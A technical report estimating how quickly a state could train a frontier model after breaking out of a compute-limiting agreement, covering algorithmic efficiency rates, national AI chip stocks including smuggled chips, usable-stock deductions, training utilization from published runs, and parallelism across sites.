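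The estimate of about threefold concerns pretraining and compares how much compute older and newer language models need to predict text equally well. The estimate of about sixfold uses combined scores on many benchmarks, so it also includes gains from post-training. Estimates of 16- to 60-fold measure catch-up, meaning how quickly the compute needed for an ability falls after a model first reaches it. Later developers know that the result is possible and can train on the output of stronger models.

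The table shows how much compute a state would need to match a model that originally took 5e26 FLOP, if each rate continued.

| Yearly reduction | After 1 year | After 2 years | After 3 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3-fold | 1.7e26 | 5.6e25 | 1.9e25 |
| 6-fold | 8.3e25 | 1.4e25 | 2.3e24 |
| 16-fold | 3.1e25 | 2.0e24 | 1.2e23 |
| 60-fold | 8.3e24 | 1.4e23 | 2.3e21 |

Even at the lowest rate, the target falls to roughly the compute of GPT-4 after three years, and the cluster that originally needed 165 days would finish in six. At the 60-fold rate, a state could match Grok 4 after three years with less compute than the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues would monitor. Sixteen H100s at 35 percent utilization could do the work in about five days, which is hard to believe. The catch-up rates probably describe the first months after a breakthrough and can't be extended for years.

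Still, a state that breaks out to match an existing model is also catching up, so the higher rates may apply to it. A threefold rate may be too low for the first year of an agreement, particularly if the state can train on the output of the model it wants to match.

Over a longer period, a halt on research might slow progress. According to *My picture of the present in AI*, algorithmic progress depends on compute for experiments as well as on labor. A cap on training would prevent developers from testing new methods at frontier scale, and a method that works on a small model may fail on a large one. Developers also couldn't learn from training ever stronger models. If the agreement caused researchers to leave the field, progress would slow further.

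But a cap on training compute would still let researchers think, run small experiments and use existing models to help with their work. Greenblatt estimated in 2026 that AI assistance with engineering sped up overall AI progress by only about 15 to 20 percent, but that help would remain available during a halt. A state preparing to break out could also keep its best researchers at work. Nobody has observed a long halt, so the estimator needs a range. After three years, the target could still be 5e26 if progress stopped completely, or about 1.9e25 if it continued at threefold a year.

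### Two targets for the later examples

The examples in the following sections use two targets, 5e26 and 5e27 FLOP, and combine them with chip speeds for 16-bit numbers.

The lower target, 5e26, is the compute estimated for Grok 4 and represents matching the frontier. It is a little under half the 1.1e27 calculated for Astra, so a state trying to match Astra in late 2026 would probably need more compute than that. If training methods became three times as efficient each year, the compute needed to match Astra would fall to 5e26 in about nine months.

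The higher target represents an attempt to go beyond today's models. According to Epoch AI, training compute for frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. Another year of that growth would raise Astra's 1.1e27 FLOP to 5.5e27 FLOP. Lee expects Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin to be able to do more than 225 GPT-4-scale training runs a month by the end of 2027, or about 4.5e27 FLOP a month. A single commercial site could then reach the higher target in about five weeks.

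At 35 percent utilization, a million H100-equivalents would take 17 days to reach the lower compute target and 165 days to reach the higher one. With 100,000 H100-equivalents, reaching the higher target would take four and a half years.

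## Counting the chips a state could use

No government publishes a count of the AI chips on its territory, so outsiders have to estimate it from evidence about sales, factories, trade, companies and buildings. Each kind of evidence covers a different part of a chip's path from the factory to the data center.

### Sales and production

Most counts start from a chip maker's revenue, which an estimator splits by chip model and divides by the price of each. Epoch AI lists $102.3 billion of computing revenue for Nvidia in the fiscal year that ended in January 2025. That would be 3.4 million chips at $30,000 each, or 2.6 million at $40,000. Epoch AI's more detailed model puts 2024 sales of Hopper chips, the generation that includes the H100 and H200, at about 2.7 million.

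Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* makes such estimates for Nvidia, Google, Amazon, AMD and Huawei. Most of its 90 percent ranges extend a factor of about 1.5 above and below the median. Its figures are most reliable for Nvidia, which has disclosed some shipment totals, and least reliable for Amazon's Trainium chips.

Sales data don't show where a chip ended up. The first buyer is often a company that assembles servers, and a cluster can take weeks or months after delivery to start working. Sales totals also leave out unsold stock, which a government could seize if it were on its territory. At the end of 2025, Nvidia held inventory worth $21 billion, about 30 percent of a quarter's sales.

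Counting parts is a way to check an estimate of how many chips a company has shipped, because the company can't ship more chips than it has parts for. Every accelerator needs processor dies (the pieces of silicon that do the calculating), fast memory and a packaging process that joins the two. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026) tracks how much of each the leading designers consume.

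That limit can be far above the number of finished chips. *Export Controls and the Future of China's AI Compute Capacity* (Ruiloba Portilla, 2025) reports that Huawei obtained 3 million dies from the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC through a proxy company in 2024, enough to match about a million H100s. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* counts 600,000 of Huawei's Ascend 910B chips and 650,000 of the newer 910C. Since each 910C contains two dies, those chips account for 1.9 million. The other 1.1 million may be faulty, in storage or waiting for memory. Huawei also gets dies from Chinese factories, so the surplus is probably larger.

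### Customs records and smuggling

Customs records can show which country received the chips, but according to World Trade Atlas, a trade statistics website, the codes cover all processors and computers and can't isolate AI accelerators. Two countries may also record the same trade very differently. According to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. The $3.2 billion gap is consistent with smuggling. It would amount to about 180,000 H100-equivalents at the ratio of chips to dollars that Epoch AI estimates for one large smuggling case.

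Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates the total number of chips smuggled into China despite US export controls, using evidence from both the export side and the Chinese side. On the export side, indictments and press investigations allege that about 282,000 H100-equivalents went missing or were on their way to China by the end of 2025. Epoch AI then adjusts for false allegations and undetected smuggling. It assumes that investigators find about 25 percent of the trade, with a range of 10 to 80 percent, so each detected chip could represent anywhere from ten smuggled chips to little more than one.

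On the Chinese side, Epoch AI multiplies the number of dealers by the number of chips each sells in a year. For 2024, it assumes 38 to 150 dealers, each selling about 200 to 12,000 chips. The export estimate has a median of 530,000 H100-equivalents, and the dealer estimate has a median of 700,000. The combined estimate is 660,000, with a 90 percent range of 290,000 to 1.6 million.

ChinaTalk's median is 452,000, and its range of 194,000 to 1.3 million overlaps almost entirely with Epoch AI's. This agreement is weaker evidence than it would be if the estimates were independent, because both build on work by the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank. CNAS (2025) estimated that smugglers brought in 140,000 chips in 2024. ChinaTalk uses that figure for 2024, and Epoch AI's dealer model uses CNAS's method and some of its assumptions.

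### Company disclosures and data center inventories

Company disclosures can allow precise estimates of chip counts. CoreWeave, which rents out Nvidia chips, reported 250,000 GPUs and 360 megawatts of capacity at the end of 2024. For 2025 it reported only its capacity, which had risen to 850 megawatts. Epoch AI divided the added capacity by the power each type of chip needs, including its share of the rest of the server, and estimated that CoreWeave had 781,000 H100-equivalents in operation. Using the ratio of chips to megawatts at OpenAI's Stargate site in Texas instead gives 734,000, which is 6 percent less.

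The largest owners disclose less. Nvidia says that about half of its data center revenue comes from the biggest cloud companies, and Epoch AI divides that half among them using analysts' estimates and the companies' capital spending. Companies may also announce purchases that they don't complete. Meta said in January 2024 that it planned to buy 340,000 Hopper chips that year but never confirmed that it had.

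It is easy to count chips twice, because the company using a chip often doesn't own it. Epoch AI estimates from OpenAI's disclosed power capacity that OpenAI uses about 1.7 million H100-equivalents, most of which belong to companies such as Microsoft and Oracle. Adding OpenAI's chips to those companies' totals would count most of them twice. Epoch AI once failed to subtract Oracle's chips from its "Other" category. According to its changelog, the correction in April 2026 removed about a million H100-equivalents, or 5 percent of the world total.

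Inventories of data centers are the best evidence of where chips are. Satellite images show the buildings and their cooling equipment, and permits show how much power the owner has applied for. An analyst can use these to estimate how many chips a site holds. The method works best for very large sites. Epoch AI's *AI chips* estimates, for example, that Huawei's data center at Horinger in Inner Mongolia has 7 percent of the computing capacity of Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the world's largest data center.

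An inventory can understate a country's total by a factor of five or ten. Epoch AI's data on large clusters cover only 10 to 20 percent of the total performance of such clusters worldwide. The Federal Reserve (2026), which uses the same data, warns that the Chinese entries are lower bounds because little information about China's clusters is public.

Ruiloba's estimate is probably too low because it treats such an inventory as a total. It puts AI computing capacity in 2025 at 1.9e20 FLOP per second for China and 9.1e20 for the United States, based on a survey of known AI supercomputers. At 1e15 FLOP per second for each H100, China would have only 190,000 H100-equivalents, fewer than CoreWeave alone has. If the survey covered 10 to 20 percent of China's chips, as the cluster data do worldwide, the real figure would be between 950,000 and 1.9 million.

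He then adds 65 percent growth to reach 3.135e20 FLOP per second. He assumes that the United States tightens controls on chips but relaxes them for cloud services. The estimate includes one year of growth, although the essay is about 2027. A second year at the same rate would bring the figure to 5.2e20.

### Converting a mixed fleet to H100-equivalents

To convert a mixed fleet to H100 equivalents, an estimator multiplies the number of each type of chip by its peak speed relative to an H100, then adds the results. Epoch AI compares 8-bit speeds and the run-time formula uses 16-bit speeds, but for most chips the ratio to an H100 is the same in both formats.

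The fleet in the table is invented. The conversion factors for the A100, H20 and Ascend 910C follow from ChinaTalk's counts.

| Chip | Number | H100-equivalents each | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia A100 (2020) | 100,000 | 0.315 | 31,500 |
| Nvidia H20 (made for China) | 400,000 | 0.15 | 60,000 |
| Nvidia H200 | 100,000 | 1 | 100,000 |
| Nvidia GB200, counted by GPU | 50,000 | 2.5 | 125,000 |
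| Huawei Ascend 910C | 150,000 | 0.77 | 115,500 |
| All | 800,000 | | 432,000 |

Half of these chips are H20s, but they provide only 14 percent of the computing power. The GB200s are 6 percent of the chips and provide 29 percent. A GB200 module holds two GPUs, so an estimator who mistook modules for GPUs would count only half of the GB200s' power.

Epoch AI considers these conversions most accurate for training, which depends mainly on calculating speed. Running a finished model depends more on how fast a chip can read its memory. The H20 has unusually fast memory for its calculating speed, and ChinaTalk thinks it is arguably better than an H100 for serving users, although it counts as less than a sixth of one. The H200 counts the same as an H100 despite having more and faster memory.

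The count also ignores the speed of the connections between chips. Nvidia made the A800 and H800 for China by slowing these connections on the A100 and H100, to comply with the US export rules of October 2022. An H800 therefore counts as a full H100, though a large cluster of H800s may train a model more slowly than the same number of H100s.

The number format can also change the ranking. The H100 can train with 8-bit floating-point numbers, but the A100 and Ascend 910C can't. Their high 8-bit speeds are for whole numbers, which developers rarely use in training. If a state trained entirely in the 8-bit floating-point format, the A100 and 910C would each count for half as much relative to an H100, and the invented fleet would shrink from 432,000 H100-equivalents to about 359,000.

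Comparisons between countries also depend on this choice. *Securing the AGI Laurel*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, calculates that five American AI developers had about 30 times the computing power China was targeting for its national computing network. It counts each H100 as 4e15 FLOP per second, about four times the chip's ordinary 16-bit speed. If the Chinese target refers to 16-bit operations, the ratio is about seven.

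### The world and the United States

Estimates of the world's chip stock at the end of 2025 are around 20 million H100-equivalents. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) gives 17.1 million, ChinaTalk cites 20 million from Epoch AI, and Epoch AI's statement that 660,000 smuggled chips are about 3 percent of the total implies 22 million. Epoch AI's usual margin of error is a factor of 1.5 in either direction, which would put the 20 million estimate between 13 and 30 million. This range is probably too wide for a total, because errors for separate chips partly cancel out.

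According to Epoch AI, the chip capacity added each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. If the total stock grew at the same rate, it would have reached about 40 million H100-equivalents by the end of September 2026. Google's chips alone accounted for 2 million of the H100-equivalents added in the third quarter of 2026.

Epoch AI's analysis of customs records suggests that 72 percent of the AI compute sold since 2022 ended up in the United States. That share of 20 million is 14.4 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, or 10 to 22 million with the same margin of error. The same share of 40 million is about 29 million in September 2026.

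Five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71 percent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI. That figure doesn't measure the share located in the United States, because some of those companies' chips are abroad and other owners, such as CoreWeave and xAI, have large numbers of chips in the country.

### China

ChinaTalk's and Epoch AI's estimates for China differ by about a million H100-equivalents. The table gives their medians for roughly the end of 2025, with 90 percent ranges where available.

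| Chips | ChinaTalk | Epoch AI |
|---|---|---|
| Legal imports | 460,000 (395,000–570,000) | 400,000, Nvidia only |
| Smuggled | 452,000 (194,000–1.3 million) | 660,000 (290,000–1.6 million) |
| Made in China | 904,000 (560,000–1.1 million) | about 800,000, by subtraction |
| Rented abroad | 1.03 million (0.6–1.8 million) | not counted |
| Total | 2.8 million (1.8–4.8 million) | about 1.9 million |

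The gap comes almost entirely from rented chips. Without them, ChinaTalk's total is 1.8 million. Epoch AI doesn't track smaller Chinese makers, such as Alibaba's T-Head and Cambricon, which account for 200,000 H100-equivalents, but its higher figure for smuggling roughly offsets this. Epoch AI's customs analysis gives China about 10 percent of the world's compute, including domestic chips. That would be 2 million at the end of 2025, which is close to ChinaTalk's total without rented chips.

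These estimates are not fully independent, because ChinaTalk takes many of its chip counts from Epoch AI. CSIS, using data from another research firm, SemiAnalysis, projected that China would have 4.6 million accelerators by the end of 2025 and the United States would have 14.3 million. Neither figure accounts for chip speed. With ChinaTalk's conversion factors, the Chinese total comes to about 1.9 million H100-equivalents.

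That match is partly luck. CSIS leaves out smuggled chips but counts 790,000 A800s and H800s, more than three times as many as ChinaTalk. It also expected 1.9 million H20-class chips, while ChinaTalk estimates that China bought 1.5 million H20s before the US government stopped sales in April 2025.

A separate ChinaTalk estimate by Nick Corvino, based on how much compute China would need to train and serve its models, is also about 2.8 million. Because it measures demand, it includes rented chips. For chips inside the country, a commenter on the ChinaTalk article cites a speech on a Chinese government website that puts the country's AI compute at 1,590,000 petaflops at the end of 2025. That is about 1.6 million H100-equivalents if it refers to 16-bit operations, or half as many if it refers to 8-bit operations. Just under 2 million seems reasonable for chips on Chinese soil, though smuggling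 alone could move that figure by several hundred thousand in either direction.

China's stock in late 2026 depends heavily on imports because its own production is small. Huawei is likely to make less than 4 percent as much AI compute as Nvidia in 2026. In January 2026 the US government began to consider licenses for selling H200s to China. Tang and Tran (2026), in *A Changing Export Control Landscape*, cite an estimate that the rules would allow just under a million H200s, which would raise the number of H100-equivalents in the country by about half. But Nvidia had shipped none by the end of January, and Beijing was approving imports selectively, in some cases only for companies that also bought Chinese chips. If China kept its 10 percent share of a world total of 40 million, it would have 4 million H100-equivalents, a number it could hardly have reached without large imports.

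### From chip stock to usable stock

In a breakout, a chip's location matters more than its owner. ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok, rents chips from the American company Oracle in Johor, Malaysia. ChinaTalk counts these chips as compute that China can use, while Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* would assign them to Oracle. If China broke out of an agreement, Oracle or the Malaysian government could cut ByteDance off. Tang and Tran note that cloud providers can in principle withdraw access in real time. An estimate of breakout time should therefore count these chips for Malaysia, not China.

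ChinaTalk also warns that long-distance delays would rule out large training runs on chips abroad. A commenter doubts this, and seems right if the whole run takes place at the foreign site, because only instructions and results then have to travel. The host's ability to cut off access is the more serious obstacle.

A state can seize foreign-owned chips in its territory, but the owner might lock it out of the software that manages the cluster, and the chip maker would probably stop providing repairs. Nvidia has developed software that can report which country some of its newest chips are in, but the company says the software can't switch them off.

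Some chips no longer work. Neither Epoch AI nor ChinaTalk subtracts failed or retired chips. This hardly matters for a stock growing 2.5-fold a year, because only about 6 percent of all the chips sold would be more than three years old. If an agreement stopped new deliveries, however, the stock would age. Assuming that 5 percent of the chips were lost each year, 14 percent would be gone after three years. A retired chip may still work, though. Tang and Tran write that American data centers are already taking H200s out of service, and a government could put such chips back into use if their owners had kept them.

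Most working chips are already in use. Epoch AI thinks that most AI compute probably doesn't go to the leading AI developers. Google and Meta, for example, use a great deal of it to choose advertisements and recommend content. A government could take chips away from such uses fairly easily, but shutting down services that companies, hospitals or the army rely on would do more damage. How many chips a government would take is a political decision, so the number can't be looked up in a database.

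The government also needs the legal power to take or use the chips. In the United States, the Defense Production Act of 1950 has let presidents require companies to put government orders first, which could secure computing time without changing who owns the chips. Outright seizure is harder to defend in court, and in 1952 the Supreme Court struck down President Truman's takeover of the steel mills. China's National Defense Mobilization Law of 2010 lets the authorities requisition civilian property after a mobilization order. Chinese officials would still have to find the chips, and many smuggled ones went to buyers who ordered a few hundred at a time.

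The next table applies these deductions to ChinaTalk's estimate for China. The first two rows use its medians, and the percentages in the later rows are illustrative. The last deduction is a placeholder for chips that lack electricity or a fast enough network.

| Step | Share removed | H100-equivalents left |
|---|---|---|
| All chips China can use | | 2,842,000 |
| Chips rented abroad | 36% | 1,816,000 |
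| Failed or retired chips | 10% | 1,634,000 |
| Chips officials can't find or seize in time | 10% | 1,471,000 |
| Chips left serving customers | 40% | 883,000 |
| Chips without power or a suitable network | 40% | 530,000 |

The usable stock is 530,000 H100-equivalents, or 19 percent of the headline figure of 2.8 million. At 35 percent utilization, the usable chips would take 31 days to reach the lower target of 5e26 FLOP, compared with six days for the full stock. The higher target of 5e27 FLOP would take 312 days instead of 58.

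Better chip counts would only partly narrow the estimate, because the share of chips the government could take is also uncertain. Applying the same deductions to the low ends of all ChinaTalk's ranges for chips inside China gives 335,000 usable chips, and applying them to the high ends gives 879,000. Using the medians and varying the share the government takes of the chips it can reach from 30 to 90 percent gives 265,000 to 794,000, a slightly wider range in relative terms.

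For the United States, both uncertainties matter much less for the lower target. If the government could use only a tenth of the 14.4 million H100-equivalents in the country at the end of 2025, the training run would take 11 or 12 days.

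## Converting peak chip speed into useful training

The formula for run time multiplies peak chip speed by utilization, which most of the examples so far have assumed is 35 percent. Developers seldom publish utilization over a whole run. They are more likely to publish how fast the chips train while the run is going, or the share of calendar time in which the run makes progress. Utilization over the whole run is the first figure, as a fraction of peak speed, multiplied by the second.

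### Model FLOP utilization

The usual measure of speed is model FLOP utilization, or MFU:

MFU = (tokens per second × FLOP per token) ÷ (chips × peak speed per chip)

The FLOP per token are about six times the number of active parameters, as in the formula for training compute. Developers often make the chips repeat some calculations to save memory, but MFU excludes these repeats because they don't advance the training. MFU also differs from the "GPU utilization" that monitoring software displays. *Evaluating MFU as a Proxy for GPU Power for Energy-Aware Simulation* (2026) notes that GPU utilization can stay high while chips wait for memory and MFU drops.

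ByteDance's *MegaScale* (2024) contains all the numbers needed for an example. The company trained a 175-billion-parameter model on 12,288 Nvidia Ampere GPUs, the generation before the H100, at 1.984 million tokens per second.

useful speed = 1.984e6 × 6 × 1.75e11 = 2.08e18 FLOP per second

peak speed = 12,288 × 3.12e14 = 3.83e18 FLOP per second

MFU = 2.08e18 ÷ 3.83e18 = 54.3%

ByteDance reports 55.2 percent. The factor of six leaves out attention, the calculation that relates the tokens in a text to each other. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives an extra term for it. Adding half of that term, because the model relates each token only to earlier ones, raises the result to 55.1 percent.

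No developer can reach an MFU of 100 percent. *Deep Ignorance* (2025) cites 794.5 trillion FLOP per second as the most an H100 achieves on matrix multiplication alone, or 80 percent of its official peak. The project averaged 558 trillion, an MFU of 56 percent.

### The share of time that counts

When chips fail, a run stops and loses the work done since its last checkpoint, a saved copy of the model and its training state. In *Google's Training Supercomputers from TPU v2 to Ironwood* (Jouppi, Lakshmanamurthy and colleagues, 2026), Google calls the share of progress that survives these losses goodput, so a system that spends 10 percent of its time on failures has a goodput of 90 percent. Google reached 93 percent for Gemini 2.5 on several groups of 8,960 TPU v5p chips, and 97 percent for Gemini 1.0 on a smaller number of TPU v4s. The paper gives no MFU for either model, so these figures can't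 be converted into utilization.

The developer Reflection measured both MFU and goodput in a 21.9-day pretraining run, described in its *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026). The run used 6,144 GB300s, which are GPUs of Nvidia's current Blackwell generation, and mainly 16-bit numbers. MFU was 21 percent in steady operation but averaged 18 percent because the chips ran slowly for a while after each restart. Goodput was 77 percent, so utilization was 0.18 × 0.77, or about 14 percent. As a check, Beam's 23.4 billion active parameters and 23.8 trillion tokens imply 3.3e24 FLOP, which is 13 percent of what the chips could have done at peak speed during the run. An estimate based on the 21 percent alone would have put the run at 13 days.

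Published chip-hours can hide the same gap. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) gives 180,000 GPU-hours per trillion tokens on 2,048 H800s. That matches the cluster running nonstop at 272.8 billion tokens a day, the speed given in *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (2025). The pretraining total of 2.66 million GPU-hours therefore leaves no room for interruptions, so either there were almost none or DeepSeek didn't count them.

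### Why chips run below their peak

Chips spend much of a run waiting for data from memory or other chips, and this share grows as chips get faster. An H800 calculates 3.2 times as fast as an A100 but reads its memory only 1.7 times as fast. ByteDance's *MegaScale-MoE* (2025) found lower MFU on faster chips for this reason, which probably also explains part of Beam's low figure.

Adding chips also lowers MFU if the amount of data per update stays the same. ByteDance's MFU fell from 59.1 percent on 3,072 GPUs to 55.2 percent on 12,288. One cause is that developers divide a large model's layers among groups of chips, and some groups are idle at the start and end of each update. DeepSeek lost about two seconds of every 20-second update this way.

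Chips spend more time waiting when they train a mixture-of-experts model. Such a model contains many small networks, called experts, and sends each token to only a few of them. The experts sit on different chips, so tokens must be sent between chips, and chips with less work wait for those whose experts receive the most tokens. ByteDance reached only 27.9 percent MFU with such a model on 1,440 H800s. Huawei's *Pangu Ultra MoE* (2025) describes a model with 718 billion parameters that started at 18.9 percent on about 4,000 Ascend chips. Huawei's engineers then overlapped communication with calculation, used memory more efficiently and moved experts between chips to even out the load. MFU rose to 30 percent on about 6,000 chips.

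Good engineering can also make up for weaker hardware. The H800's slowed connections carry 400 gigabytes per second within each server, against 900 for the H100. DeepSeek designed its model so that each token went to at most four servers, and still reached 38.9 percent. (The same run scores 43.7 percent if one counts attention between every pair of tokens, including pairs the model ignores.)

Since the chips update the model together, one slow chip can hold back thousands. ByteDance found that some servers took about 10 percent longer than the rest to do the same calculation, and removing them raised MFU slightly. During Meta's training of Llama 3.1 405B, midday heat changed the training speed by 1 to 2 percent.

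### Failures and restarts

Meta trained Llama 3.1 405B on up to 16,384 H100s, using 16-bit numbers, at an MFU of 38 to 43 percent. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) lists 466 interruptions in 54 days, of which 419 were unexpected. Faults in the GPUs and their memory caused 268 of those. Meta still kept effective training time above 90 percent, so each interruption took up less than 17 minutes on average. Only three interruptions needed significant manual work, and automation handled the rest.

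Reflection lost far more time to restarts. Training resumed after a median of 9.7 minutes but took another 34 minutes to reach 90 percent of normal speed. The company restarted training 103 times, about 1.6 times as often per chip as Meta did after unexpected failures. Failure rates vary even more between clusters. *TrainMover* (2024) cites an average of 7.9 hours between failures for Meta jobs on 1,024 GPUs, a failure rate per chip roughly six times that of the Llama run.

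At the failure rate of the Llama run, a cluster of 100,000 chips would have an unexpected failure every 30 minutes. If each failure stopped the whole run for 17 minutes, the state would lose more than half of its training time. A developer working at that scale has to recover faster or replace failed parts while the rest keep working. Google's TPU systems have optical switches that route around broken machines. Reflection used only 64 of the 72 GPUs in each rack for the main run and kept the others as spares, so it had to install about 6,900 chips to train on 6,144.

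The table lists the measured cases. Those from 2024 are mainly of historical interest because the chips, and often the type of model, have since changed.

| Run | Chips | Number format | MFU | Share of time | Utilization |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ByteDance, 175 billion parameters (2024) | 12,288 Ampere GPUs | 16-bit | 55% | over 90%, on a similar run | about 50% |
| Llama 3.1 405B (2024) | up to 16,384 H100s | 16-bit | 38–43% | over 90% | 34–39% or more |
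| DeepSeek-V3 (2024) | 2,048 H800s | largely 8-bit | 39% of 16-bit peak | | |
| ByteDance, mixture of experts (2025) | 1,440 H800s | 16-bit | 28% | | |
| Pangu Ultra MoE (2025) | about 6,000 Ascends | presumably 16-bit | 30% | | |
| Gemini 2.5 (2025) | several groups of 8,960 TPU v5ps | | | 93% | |
| Beam (2026) | 6,144 GB300s | 16-bit | 18% | 77% | 14% |

### Peak speeds that are too high

Nvidia often advertises a peak speed that assumes sparsity, meaning that the chip can skip half the multiplications because half the numbers, in a fixed pattern, are zero. Ordinary training doesn't meet that condition, so the estimate should use the dense speed, which assumes no skipping. *Format-Aware Fusion for Fast FP4 Pretraining* (2026) notes that Nvidia's figure for a rack of 72 GB200 GPUs, 3.6e17 FLOP per second at 16-bit precision, is the sparse speed and that the dense speed is half of it. The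 dense speed is therefore 2.5e15 FLOP per second per GPU. Using the sparse speed would have doubled the result for GPT-6 Astra from 1.1e27 to 2.2e27 FLOP.

Mixing number formats can make the estimate wrong by another factor of two. DeepSeek did much of its training in 8-bit, but its 38.9 percent MFU is measured against the H800's 16-bit peak. The useful speed was 385 trillion FLOP per second per chip. Multiplying 38.9 percent by the 8-bit peak would wrongly give 770 trillion. Measured against the 8-bit peak, DeepSeek's MFU was about 19 percent. The commenter who estimated 1e27 FLOP for Claude Mythos Preview assumed 40 percent of the 8-bit peak, about twice what DeepSeek achieved.

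Making both mistakes overstates a chip's speed by a factor of four. An H100's 989 trillion operations per second becomes almost 4,000 trillion, the figure CSIS used. The 165-day run on 100,000 H100-equivalents would seem to take 83 days with one mistake and 41 with both.

### Reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning, the model first generates attempts at a task, one token at a time. Memory speed is the main limit on this step, as it is when a finished model serves users, because the chips have to read parameters from memory again for each new token. Chips may also wait while the model uses other software or a program scores the result. Reflection used about 10,500 GB300s for four weeks of reinforcement learning, with 3.9 to 5.4 chips generating text for every chip used for training.

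That ratio allows a rough estimate of utilization. Generating a token takes about two FLOP per parameter, and training on it takes six. Suppose four chips generate tokens for each chip that trains, the developer trains on every generated token once, and the training chip reaches 13.7 percent MFU, as Reflection's did when it trained on long texts before this stage. The four generating chips then add a third to the training chip's useful work, so the five chips together reach 3.7 percent of their combined peak.

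If a tenth of a 5e26 FLOP target were reinforcement learning at 4 percent utilization, 100,000 H100-equivalents would need 145 days for the reinforcement learning and 149 days for the rest. The total is 294 days, compared with 165 if all the training ran at the higher utilization of the rest. Reflection had not trained a model this large before, and bigger developers may well achieve higher utilization.

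An estimator needs this separate figure only if the target comes from counting operations. The estimate for Astra came from chip-hours, which already include any time the chips spent writing text during the run, so using the same 35 percent to convert the FLOP back into chip-hours cancels the error. China's H20s are also more useful at this stage than their rating in H100-equivalents would imply.

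### Values for the estimate

The values below are judgments based on the measured cases. They are for pretraining at one site, since linking distant sites causes further losses. The run times are for 5e26 FLOP on 100,000 H100-equivalents.

| Developer | Case | MFU | Share of time | Utilization | Run time (days) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experienced | Low | 22% | 90% | 20% | 289 |
| Experienced | Middle | 38% | 92% | 35% | 165 |
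| Experienced | High | 47% | 96% | 45% | 129 |
| Hasty state project | Low | 16% | 50% | 8% | 723 |
| Hasty state project | Middle | 20% | 75% | 15% | 386 |
| Hasty state project | High | 28% | 90% | 25% | 231 |

For an experienced developer, the middle value of 35 percent follows Llama 3.1 and DeepSeek-V3. Both used H100-generation chips, so it may be too high for a stock of mostly Blackwell chips. The low value is close to what Reflection reached near the end of its run. The high value requires an MFU slightly better than Meta's best and a share of time spent on useful training similar to Google's. ByteDance's 50 percent seems out of reach because it came from older chips and a model that didn't use mixture-of-experts.

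Several measurements support an MFU of about 20 percent for a hasty project. Huawei started at 18.9 percent. *Mecellem Models* (2026) reports 18.7 to 20.7 percent for small models on H100s in MareNostrum 5, a public supercomputer in Spain. Reflection's 77 percent is a reasonable estimate for the share of time, since Reflection, like such a project, was training its first large model on new machines.

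The low value allows for runs that lose more time. The *Salamandra Technical Report* (2025), on a family of Spanish-built models, attributes extra faulty GPUs and maintenance stops to the brand-new cluster, and says the team had to resubmit the job by hand after every error. *Efficient Training of Large Language Models on Distributed Infrastructures* (2024) mentions a run that should have taken about 25 days at its MFU but took about 57, so only 44 percent of the time went to useful training.

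An estimate for a state that took over a working developer, with its staff and cluster, could use the values for experienced developers. Porting the software to unfamiliar chips would take time before the run, and MFU might still be low at first. But a hasty project would probably improve during the run. Reflection restarted its run with a set of fixes, which raised goodput from 73 to 92 percent for the last fifth. A project with a year of training ahead would have time to make similar fixes, so the 723-day estimate is probably too pessimistic.

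## Joining scattered chips into one training run

The utilization values above are for chips at one site, but most states' chips are spread across many sites. At the end of 2025, the largest data centers each held about 300,000 H100-equivalents, less than 2 percent of the world's total, according to Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025). A state that wants to use a million chips for one run will probably have to join several sites.

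Joining scattered chips is hard because each update to the parameters builds on the one before. No chip processes the whole batch, so each one needs results from the others before it can go on. Ege Erdil of Epoch AI explains in Transformer's *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare — yet* that every transfer has a fixed delay for loading and unloading data. Longer distances add to this delay because they involve more connections and because signals in fiber travel at only two thirds of the speed of light.

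### Three ways to divide the work

In data parallelism, each group of chips holds a full copy of the model and processes its own share of the batch. Each group calculates a gradient, a list of numbers showing how to change each parameter, and the groups average their gradients before updating their copies. In pipeline parallelism, each group holds some of the model's layers and passes its results to the group that holds the next ones. In tensor parallelism, the chips divide the calculations inside each layer and combine their partial results before moving on.

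Erdil and Schneider-Joseph (2024) work out the traffic for each method in *Data movement limits to frontier model training*. The formulas below give how many numbers k groups exchange in total per update. N is the number of parameters, b is the number of tokens in a batch, L is the number of layers, and d is the model's width, which is how many numbers represent each token between layers.

data parallelism: 2N(k − 1)

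pipeline parallelism: 2bd(k − 1)

tensor parallelism: 4Lbd(k − 1)

With 100 layers, tensor parallelism creates 200 times as much traffic as pipeline parallelism. It also makes the chips wait at every layer. If two sites 1,000 km apart shared each layer, a signal would take 5 milliseconds to cross, and the 200 crossings needed to go forward and back through 100 layers would add one second. Developers therefore use tensor parallelism only between chips close together.

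Pipeline parallelism sends less data but leaves some groups idle at the start and end of each update. If p groups follow a simple schedule and the batch is cut into m pieces, the idle share is (p − 1) ÷ (p − 1 + m). Eight groups would be idle 47 percent of the time with eight pieces and 10 percent with 64. Better schedules can remove almost all of this idle time.

Training runs that span several sites usually use data parallelism between them. The sites exchange data only once per update, and the amount doesn't grow with the batch size, so larger batches give the chips more work between exchanges.

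### The size of one exchange

At 16 bits per parameter, the gradient for a trillion-parameter model is 16 terabits, or 2 terabytes. If two groups of chips each hold a copy of the model, each group has to send the other that much data per update.

Suppose the two groups together have 100,000 H100-equivalents at 35 percent utilization, the model uses all its parameters for every token, and a batch contains 63 million tokens, the largest batch DeepSeek-V3 used. Each update then takes 6 × 1e12 × 6.3e7 = 3.8e20 FLOP, or 10.8 seconds of calculation. The table shows how much time the exchange adds if the chips wait for it. The speeds come from Epoch AI's figures for network equipment.

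| Connection | Speed (terabits per second) | Time per exchange | Added to run time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same building, ten racks of 72 GPUs on each side | 288 | 0.06 seconds | 0.5% |
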